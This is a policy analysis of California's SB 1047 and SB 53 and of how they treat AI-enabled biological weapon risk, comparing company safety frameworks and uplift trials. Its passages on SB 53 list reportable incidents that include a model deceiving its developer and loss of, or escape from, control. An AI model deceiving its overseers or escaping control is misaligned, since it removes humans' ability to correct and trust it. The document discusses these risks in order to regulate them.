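The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had written to Wiener on 2 August, argued that without standard metrics both auditors and the companies they audited would struggle. Courts would have struggled too, because without an accepted biological test, a judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have had to rely heavily on what other developers did.

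### Whether there was evidence of harm

Lofgren's second premise was that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. She cited the paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues. It supports the narrower claim that most misuse studies had not measured the added risk, which does not show that the risk is small.

Opponents outside Congress made a broader version of the argument. NetChoice (2024), a trade group for internet companies, and its allies sent Newsom a joint letter asking for a veto. They called mass-casualty CBRN harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a model to cause one. They also quoted research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. That finding, if correct, is relevant to whether a model might act against people by itself, but it has little to do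 with misuse, where a human attacker supplies the intention and needs only advice.

Wiener described the risks as "well-documented". He relied largely on expert opinion:

- Bloomberg had reported that national security experts saw models rapidly approaching a dangerous level of skill in building biological weapons.
- An expert who had tested one model intensively said such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good".
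- Esvelt expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.
- OpenAI and Anthropic had both named CBRN capabilities as a potential threat from their own models, and NIST recommended testing for them.

These people were well placed to judge, and the companies had little reason to exaggerate a danger that invited regulation. Wiener had documented informed concern, but none of his evidence compared what people can do with a model and without one, and he cited none of the uplift studies then available. Speaking in Sacramento three days later, Esvelt put "soon" at two to five years.

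Gandhi went further, writing that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical" and that AI systems had already given practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons. He did not mention that a model can give some practical assistance and still mislead a beginner at a later step, which is roughly how Esvelt described the models of the time.

Lofgren's premise therefore holds for 2024, but it is a weak reason to reject the bill. SB 1047 was about models that companies had not yet trained, and lawmakers who wait for evidence of mass casualties will get it only after people have died. A record of how quickly models were improving at weapons-related tasks would have been more useful evidence. The closest thing to such a record was the remark about a year's improvement, which was one tester's impression.

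Lofgren also complained that the bill ignored harms that were already visible, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener refuted this objection by listing nine other bills on such subjects before the same legislature and explaining that California normally takes up bills one at a time. The eight House members repeated the complaint anyway in their later letter. Lofgren had accused the bill of dwelling on "hypothetical existential risks", a label Wiener rejected. They added "extreme misuse scenarios", which is a fairer description of a biological attack.

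### Whether to control materials instead

Lofgren and Eshoo made their most specific argument about biology in the letter to Rivas. They wrote that the country should deal with CBRN weapons by concentrating on federal rules for the "physical tools" needed to make them. They thought SB 1047 would do little to hinder anyone trying to build a weapon, because developers in another state could publish the weights of capable modified models and Californians could download them.

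Wiener did not address the point about physical tools in his written reply, which he had sent eight days earlier. The idea behind that point is sound, because a control on materials works whether or not the attacker used a model.

The argument depends on the physical controls being in place. Lofgren and Eshoo said that "robust controls" already covered many of the physical threats, while federal agencies and Congress were considering more, but the controls on synthetic DNA were incomplete. In an April 2024 letter published by Rep. Julia Brownley's office (2024), members of Congress were still urging the White House to develop a screening framework "effectively and without delay". They were referring to an executive order by President Biden that relied partly on federal purchasing restrictions, which would not by themselves apply to private buyers. More than two years later, Quartz (2026)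 reports, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those asking Congress to make screening mandatory. California passed its own law on DNA orders that September.

Lawmakers could have required both DNA-order screening and model testing, since screening orders does not make it harder to test a model. Lofgren and Eshoo gave a good reason to want physical controls as well, but they did not show that model testing would be useless.

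Their point about other states was right only about models with public weights, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters and block users everywhere at once. Even for open models, Wiener had written that the duties would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, saying the text contained no such link to the state. But under either reading, a foreign developer with no business in California could have published a model freely, and no state law could have done much about it.

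### OpenAI and the case for leaving it to Washington

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) accepted that government should address CBRN risks but wrote that they were "best managed by the federal government", whose agencies had the technical expertise and access to intelligence. It said that states competing for the few available specialists would spread them too thinly. OpenAI did not argue that the tests were infeasible, and it pointed to the voluntary commitments on safety and evaluations it had made to the White House.

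The argument about expertise is serious for biology, because judging whether a model's answers would help a weapon-maker can require classified knowledge, and the Attorney General of California has no laboratory for such work. But Congress had not directed any federal agency to require companies to test models for biological risk. OpenAI named three federal bills that it supported. By its description, one would have backed the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, another concerned a national research resource, and the third would have trained more workers. None of those aims would require a company to run such tests. Wiener and Gandhi both answered the general argument for federal action by noting how little technology legislation Congress had passed, and Gandhi added that Congress could always override a state law.

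### Who answers for an attack

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unnecessary because making a biological weapon is already a federal crime. It is, but criminal law punishes the attacker, usually after the attack, and does nothing about a company that helped unintentionally. It also may not deter someone who expects to die or never to be caught. Andreessen Horowitz's argument would also count against the House members' controls on physical tools, which would likewise add to an existing prohibition.

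Other opponents thought the bill would hold the wrong party responsible. The trade group CCIA (2024) told Assembly members on 23 August that a developer could be liable even if a third party had fine-tuned its model on CBRN data the developer had never used. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials that someone might make into something dangerous. Meta, which releases its Llama models openly, had raised concerns similar to the House members', according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

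Surman's comparison only partly helps his side, because governments do restrict some raw materials, including those for weapons. CCIA's example is harder to dismiss. It seems unfair to blame the general model's developer if the dangerous knowledge came from the added data. But the general model may contribute most of the skill that makes the new data usable, and only its developer can test for that before release. The enrolled bill left courts to decide how much the original model had contributed. Developers of open models had good reason to dislike that uncertainty, as they did, because they could not withdraw a model if a court ruled against them.

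Li (2024), a Stanford computer scientist who had founded an AI company, warned in Fortune that the bill would harm the parts of the field that were already at a disadvantage, including universities. She also wrote that developers could not "predict every possible use of their model". Marcus quotes and disputes this line in *Dear Fei-Fei*. Li was plainly right about most uses, but the bill was concerned with a short list of extreme harms. A developer can ask virologists whether its model gives dangerous help without foreseeing every other use. A deeper objection, discussed in a later section, is that the virologists' answer may not mean much unless the developer knows who will use the model.

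### The computer scientists who supported the bill

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, backed the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which they signed with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The four warned that people could misuse AI to "develop dangerous weapons" but did not mention biology. They acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but considered them probable enough to make testing necessary. They thought some catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades".

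They understood better than almost anyone how fast models were improving, but the forecast also depended on how much a better model would help someone in a laboratory, and Esvelt was the more relevant expert on that. The two kinds of judgment supported the same conclusion. Bengio (2024) called the bill "technically sound", and Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth" in a separate statement that Wiener's office circulated.

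Bengio and colleagues also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. Wiener made much the same argument in Sacramento. The argument is clever but weak, because a company that thought the danger imaginary would still have to pay auditors, write protocols and risk a lawsuit over paperwork. It could oppose the bill for those reasons without secretly believing in the danger.

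### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) first criticized the bill for regulating only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

This is Newsom's best argument on biology, because SB 1047 would have covered almost no biological design tools. He did not mention these tools or give any other example. But the obvious remedy would have been to add a second rule for specialized models, and the veto left no legal duty to test the large models either. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

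His second criticism was that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a "high-risk" environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would instead apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. These criteria give the wrong answer for biological misuse. A chatbot on an ordinary website might help an anonymous user work out why a virology experiment failed. It makes no critical decision and needs no sensitive data, so by these criteria it looks harmless. A hospital system that decides which patients to treat first meets all three criteria but is of no use to someone making a weapon.

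Rules based on deployment suit harms that depend on where an organization uses a system, such as unfair hiring, but the danger of biological misuse depends on what the model can do for someone who hides their purpose. The phrase about basic functions was also misleading, since the bill would have required the developer to check the underlying model for a few extreme abilities and set no standards for drafting emails or summarizing documents.

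Newsom's third complaint concerned evidence. He would not accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the term, but it presumably means studying how models' abilities change over time. This was reasonable to want in 2024, when the biological evidence consisted largely of expert opinion. SB 1047 would have helped produce such analysis by requiring developers to test each covered model and keep replicable records for years. Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. That was too strong, because the bill rested on a plausible forecast and most of the measurements to support it had yet to be made.

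Newsom rejected several of the opponents' other arguments. He disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and with those who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Like Lofgren, he demanded better science. Both also wrote of the need "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", though this does not prove that he took the phrase from her letter.

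Newsom's veto message does not contain the words "biological", "weapon" or "CBRN". He listed the risks that other bills dealt with, including deepfakes, threats to privacy and lost jobs, and described state agencies' work on threats to critical infrastructure. He did not mention that the first harm on the bill's list was a mass-casualty weapon, nor did he discuss Esvelt's forecast or controlling materials instead of models. His criticisms apply to AI regulation in general, and it is unclear from the message whether he found the biological evidence too thin, expected federal agencies to handle the problem, or gave it little thought.

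Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a size threshold can include harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. Wiener had a fairer complaint about timing, saying he would have welcomed the governor's views while the legislature could still amend the bill.

In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue. Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Li to propose new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reports that he wanted a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk settings, but SB 53 has no such limit. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date from which SB 1047's penalties would have applied. Relative to Esvelt's forecast, the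 veto caused little delay, and its larger effect was to reduce what California could require.

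## SB 53: what the 2025 law requires about biological risk

Until July 2025, SB 53 was a modest bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster for researchers. Senator Scott Wiener added rules on catastrophic harm only after a group of experts published its final report. Newsom had appointed the group after vetoing SB 1047.

### What the Working Group said about biology

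Newsom's experts formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They released a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the final version incorporated public comments on the draft.

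Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, did not argue for or against any bill. They placed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence", unlike scams and privacy violations, for which there was already clear evidence of harm. They wrote that the evidence on CBRN weapons and novices had grown even since the March draft. Most of their examples came from the developers themselves:

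- In February 2025, OpenAI rated its CBRN risk as medium, and Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards.
- In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.
- In May, Anthropic added the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
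- OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

The February statements predate the draft, so they cannot show growth since March. None of the examples compares what beginners can do with and without a model, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that there were no common standards for measuring how AI adds to human capabilities. Still, the developers' warnings had become more serious within a few months, which gave a rough version of the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047.

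Bommasani and colleagues also argued that lawmakers need not wait for observed harm before acting. They wrote that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk and, because the evidence was inconclusive, to adopt policies that would produce more evidence, such as disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. But they warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". Tobacco companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in private research while encouraging doubt in public, so the Working Group wanted independent parties to verify AI companies' claims. The final version of SB 53 adopted the advice on disclosure but left out most of the verification.

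### The July and September versions

On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced that SB 53 would require the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report serious incidents to the Attorney General. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* gave "model-enabled CBRN threats" as an example of a serious incident.

The bill became stricter a week later. Its casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July. Developers would have had to state the point at which they considered a capability dangerous, and to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached it. The committee compared a company assessing itself to a student grading their own exam, and from 2030 developers would also have needed a yearly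 outside audit.

The July amendments set penalties in tiers, which Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, gives in full:

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million |
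| Knowing, with such a risk, later times | $10 million |

On 5 September, legislators narrowed the bill again to address opposition concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from 11 September. They removed the audit requirement, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and ended the Attorney General's power to update who was covered. They also replaced the penalty tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

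The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected only companies that had knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For a minor mistake, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million, although the penalty must still depend on severity. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups complained that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked unsuccessfully for 60 days to fix violations.

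The changes to incident reporting matter more for biology. The July version of the bill made any unauthorized access to a model's weights reportable. The signed law covers such access only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company whose most capable model is stolen does not have to tell the state under this clause until someone is hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The signed law also lacks the duty to report when a model first reaches a dangerous capability.

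### The definition of catastrophic risk

All of SB 53's biological duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a biological risk must meet all of these conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, would "materially contribute" to the harm.
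3. More than 50 people would be killed or seriously hurt, or property losses would exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

The law does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as material. If a model added a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed millions, a company might call the risk immaterial because the chance is so small. The state could reply that the risk is material because the expected number of deaths is large. The state's argument is more sensible, but the text does not settle the question.

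SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is clearer than the "mass casualties" in SB 1047, which had no number. The threshold is low for a contagious virus and fairly high for a poison. An attack that seriously injured 51 people would qualify even if nobody died. An attack that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would qualify only if it also did $1 billion in damage. Falling share prices don't count as damage, but the law leaves open whether a business's lost income during an outbreak would count.

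The July text also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". If someone used a model to make a toxin and poisoned ten people in each of six cities, all 60 victims would have counted together under the July text. A developer could now argue that there were six incidents, each too small to qualify. An epidemic that began with one release would presumably be a single incident, however long it lasted.

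The law does not define "expert-level assistance" either. The committee's September analysis contrasts a search engine, which might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine the information and guide the person through making a pathogen. The phrase therefore seems to describe the quality of the help, so even a beginner could receive expert-level assistance.

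This standard differs from biological uplift. A model might greatly help a beginner with elementary explanations, but that help might fall outside the definition. Still, anyone making a weapon able to harm more than 50 people would probably need expert help at some stage. A model might also give a trained virologist expert advice the virologist did not need, which the words "materially contribute" probably exclude.

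### Casualties and expert assistance are not alternatives

Summaries of the law often break up this definition in the wrong place. FPF's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists mass casualties or $1 billion in damage as one kind of catastrophic risk and expert-level help with a weapon as another. Under the law, the two have to occur together:

catastrophic risk = (more than 50 casualties **or** more than $1 billion in damage) **and** (help with a CBRN weapon **or** a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight **or** escape from control)

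If a model's bad medical advice killed 200 patients, the risk would be catastrophic under FPF's version but not under the law, because none of the three listed kinds of conduct occurred. FPF's version would also cover expert help with a chemical weapon that could kill only one person, which the law does not. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted soon after the signing, describes the structure correctly.

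The law applies even if nobody has died. A developer must consider whether its model could foreseeably contribute to an attack on that scale.

### What a large developer must do

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must:

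1. Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This explains, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from theft.
2. Review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
3. Publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card will do.
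4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
5. Report critical safety incidents.
6. Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

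The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. Biological test results are obvious candidates for redaction, since a detailed account of what a model did well could help an attacker. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's clause that would have let the Attorney General see an unredacted protocol on request.

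### What it need not do

SB 53 does not set a biological threshold, name a test or passing score, or prohibit the release of a dangerous model. One company might treat a model as dangerous if it helps undergraduates with virology, while another might do so only if the model can guide a beginner through an entire weapons project. Both would comply if they published their thresholds and followed their frameworks.

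The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticizes this freedom in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that a company could say in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. This is probably a slight exaggeration. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General could argue that a page saying the company does nothing is not a framework. But a few vague paragraphs on each topic might well be enough. The committee wrote that the bill only asks developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with the risks.

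ARI is right that SB 53 itself does not require a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a released model to reduce that risk. Such a duty can come only from the company's framework. If the company promises in its framework to withhold any model that crosses a certain threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law. This differs from the voluntary promises of 2024, which the state could not enforce in this way.

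The company can also rewrite its promises. Because it has 30 days to publish a material change, the law appears to let it weaken a threshold, release the model, and explain the change afterward. Outsiders might notice the change sooner, since the transparency report is due at release, but the state could not stop the release on the ground that the new threshold was too lax.

In SB 53's opening findings, legislators wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. They stated this as an expectation, whereas SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a legal duty.

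### Frontier developers below $500 million

A frontier developer with less revenue must also publish a transparency report, but the report needs only seven items: the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. None of these items requires any information about biology. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* and FPF both state that every frontier developer must include its risk assessments, but the law requires this only of large ones.

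Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. However, the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that failed to report an incident would break the law, but SB 53 provides no fine for it.

The trade groups objected to this division, arguing that the bill's requirements should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's size. They quoted the Working Group's warning that small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. On biology they have a good point, because a developer's high revenue doesn't make its model more useful to an attacker. The threshold spares startups the cost of compliance, but a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can usually afford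 to document how it tests for weapons risks. A narrower requirement to do only that would have cost little.

### Public information under the two bills

SB 53 excludes information that is already public elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other source is a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but for information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from another source.

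SB 53's exclusion for public information does not mention ordinary people, so it covers a method in an obscure virology journal even if only a specialist would find or understand it. The requirement that the information be public in a similar form narrows the exclusion, so a plan that a model assembles from twenty public papers is not excluded unless someone has published a similar plan.

SB 1047 excluded only other covered models as public sources, but SB 53 excludes all general-purpose models ("foundation models"), whatever their size. A developer therefore cannot defend its model by showing that a free chatbot gives the same answer. It could still point to a specialized biological tool, which may not be a foundation model.

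Like SB 1047, SB 53 leaves unclear how to treat a chatbot's answer that someone has posted on a website. The website is not a foundation model, but the information came from one.

### The two bills clause by clause

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological harm | Mass casualties from a CBRN weapon | More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, with expert-level help from the model |
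| Main duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Models above 10^26 operations, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Testing | Assess every covered model before release | Follow the company's framework and summarize its assessments |
| Test records | Replicable detail, kept while the model is available and five years more | No general rule; redacted material kept for five years |
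| Safeguards | Reasonable care to put appropriate ones in place | Whatever the framework promises |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None; the company says how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, and only after harm or imminent risk | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
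| Injunctions | Available for any violation | Not mentioned, except in whistleblower cases |

### The same model under SB 53

In the earlier example, a company spent $150 million training a model above the compute threshold. In its trial, 10 in 100 beginners had a workable plan without the model, compared with 30 in 100 with the model and 12 in 100 after the company added filters.

If the developer had $400 million in revenue, it could release the model without running the trial, and it would not have to publish the result if it ran the trial anyway.

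If its revenue was $2 billion, the outcome would depend on its framework. Suppose the framework requires filters once a model at least doubles beginners' success. The trial shows a threefold increase, so the company must add the filters. It then repeats the trial, finds only a 1.2-fold increase, and publishes a summary of both results. If the framework had instead set the threshold at a fivefold increase, the company could have released the same model without filters. It would still have complied with the law, though readers of its report might think the release reckless.

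Publishing a model's weights would not change the analysis much. SB 1047 would have required the company to consider what users could do after removing the safeguards. SB 53 requires this only to the extent that the company's own framework does, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk is broad enough to include harm from an altered copy of the model.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 when a company breaks a safety commitment but nobody is hurt. If the company's framework promised a trial with beginners and the company skipped it, the state could seek up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, it could most likely have sought only an injunction. After an attack, SB 1047 would have been stricter, with a maximum penalty of $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum would still be $1 million per violation, less than 1 percent of what the model cost to train.

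### Whether a foiled attack is reportable

Suppose the police arrest a man who has made a biological weapon with expert-level help from a chatbot but has not released it, and the developer learns of this from its records. SB 53 probably does not require the developer to tell the state.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three concern the theft or alteration of model weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer, and none of these has happened. The fourth is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the developer has no such harm to report because the man has hurt nobody.

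The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents that put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. A weapon that is about to be used creates such a danger, but that danger alone does not trigger the rule, because a critical safety incident must already have occurred.

It would be difficult for a court to read the word "harm" out of the definition, but there is a reasonable argument that developers must report even when no harm has occurred. The committee's September analysis describes the 24-hour rule as covering "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon", with no mention of casualties. This may have been a loose description, since the committee used the same example in July, when the wording on harm was already the same. Wiener's July announcement referred to CBRN "threats". The California Legislature also instructed courts to interpret the law liberally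 to achieve its purposes, one of which is to warn the authorities in time.

An attack that partly succeeds is harder to classify. If a weapon capable of killing thousands killed ten people, the attack would have caused harm and posed a real risk of catastrophe. The clause does not explicitly require the harm itself to exceed 50 casualties. A cautious developer would report the attack, but one that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialized.

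Most companies would probably call the police immediately in all of these cases. The gap matters more for what the state learns about attacks that the police have already stopped. Those attacks would be some of the best evidence available on whether models help people make weapons, and one of the Working Group's main reasons for recommending incident reports was to produce evidence.

### Disclosure or prescription

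The best argument for SB 53's approach is that nobody in 2025 knew which biological test the law should require. Lofgren's objection to SB 1047, that developers lacked standardized evaluations, applies much less to a law that lets each company choose its own tests and requires it to report the results. A company can adopt a better test without waiting for the legislature. According to the July analysis, outside experts can also check a model against its developer's published thresholds.

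Anthropic also supported the bill for a competitive reason. In a letter that the committee quotes, it wrote that without such a law, developers might face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic already published a safety framework and system cards, so the law would require little change from it and would hold its rivals to similar practices. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is sound.

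ARI called SB 53 a good first step but thought it lacked verification, minimum standards and any power to respond to an emergency. It quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act. The version that the state legislature passed required developers to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks.

Verification is the more serious problem. According to ARI, the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The September amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, and the committee noted that this leaves out external testers. Developers often hire outside specialists for biological testing, so some of the people best placed to notice a misleading summary have no protection under SB 53 if they report it.

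A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban on misleading statements would encourage companies to say less about catastrophic risk. Another reader replied that the law also requires companies to publish their frameworks and assessments. That is true, but a company's lawyers may still advise its executives to avoid the subject in interviews.

Critics who say SB 53 lost its force are right in two ways: it lacks SB 1047's power to stop a release, and its audit requirement was deleted. Defenders can justify the first change by pointing to the poor state of biological testing. That argument doesn't justify deleting the audits, because an auditor needs only a company's records, not an agreed biological test, to check whether the company did what it promised in its framework. The July committee had already postponed the audit requirement to 2030 because it accepted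 that there were too few qualified auditors in 2025.

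## How developers report biological risk under SB 53, and who checks

SB 53 leaves each large developer to decide how much biological help from a model is too much. The developer states that limit in its frontier AI framework, and California can hold the developer to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed this kind of document in 2023, before the law existed, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

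### Where five companies drew the line

The thresholds below are paraphrased from the 2025 editions of five companies' policies. Companies revise these documents often. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the top threshold for cyberattacks.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What crosses the line | What follows |
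|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a CBRN weapon and using it | Stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights |
| OpenAI | Novices with some relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release |
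| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough help to add severe expected harm in set scenarios | Mitigations and an internal review before release |
| Meta | Attackers of low, moderate or high skill, depending on the weapon | Significant help toward a catastrophic attack, with a higher level for a model that would uniquely make one possible | No release until the risk falls; at the higher level, development stops |
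| xAI | Anyone who sends a restricted request | Answering 1 in 20 or more of those requests | No deployment until the rate falls |

Only xAI gave a number, and it measures how often the model refuses, not how much it could help. In the earlier example, the fictional company's model tripled the number of beginners with a workable plan, until filters removed most of the effect. Under a rule like xAI's, that model would pass once the filters worked, even if nobody knew about the threefold increase. Under a rule like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, the increase itself could trigger the safeguards. But the company would decide what "significant" and "meaningful" mean, and it might decide that a plan for a harmless stand-in project is too far from a weapon to count.

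OpenAI and Meta also used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a rival's chatbot could not make OpenAI's model look less dangerous. Meta asked whether an attacker could get the same result with existing resources, so its baseline rises whenever anyone releases a capable model. Like OpenAI's approach, SB 53 does not count other general-purpose models as public sources, but it does not require companies to exclude those models when they set their own thresholds.

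Anthropic and OpenAI each had a higher threshold for models that help experts. Anthropic's covered help to state weapons programs with moderate resources. OpenAI's covered models that could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, or could do all the work without a human. These thresholds address the worst attacks and are the hardest to test, because a company cannot easily run a trial with members of a state weapons program.

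### What a full biological report looks like, and a thin one

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025. It is older than SB 53 and describes a model that later ones have far surpassed, but its biological section is a good example of what a developer can publish. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic asked whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, the threshold in the table.
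2. It gave the model sets of questions on virology and laboratory work. Some came from SecureBio, the organization that Kevin Esvelt co-founded.
3. It had weapons specialists question the model at length and judge the answers.
4. It ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet and others also had the model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was about 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Opus 4.
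5. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it with the stronger safeguards. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold for state programs.

A score of 63% is a grade for a written plan and does not measure the chance of making a weapon. Outsiders supplied some of the questions and graded some of the work, but Anthropic itself judged from the scores whether the model was safe to release.

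Anthropic withheld the plans and the detailed rubric with good reason, since both would interest an attacker. Readers can therefore check Anthropic's arithmetic but not the quality of the plans.

xAI published much less about Grok 4. It released that model in July 2025 without a system card and added a short one about six weeks later, with benchmark scores and refusal rates for biology but no trial with human participants. A delay like that would now break SB 53, which requires the transparency report at release. The thinness probably would not, because the law asks for a summary of whatever assessments the company's framework promises. A company that promises little has little to summarize.

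### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The law is stricter with a company that breaks a specific promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators that explains how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's definition of the risks it covers includes "foreseeable and material" ones, a phrase also used in SB 53.

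The framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories, one of them CBRN, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. Each tier has its own mitigations. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned no tier in any category to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

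OpenAI had assessed these models, but under its older Preparedness Framework, the source of the threshold in the table. It calls that document the foundation of its approach and describes the newer one as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements. This is a poor answer for loss of control, one of the four categories, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of it. It is a better answer for biology because the Preparedness Framework does have biological thresholds, so OpenAI may have assessed the biological risk and only left out the tier label.

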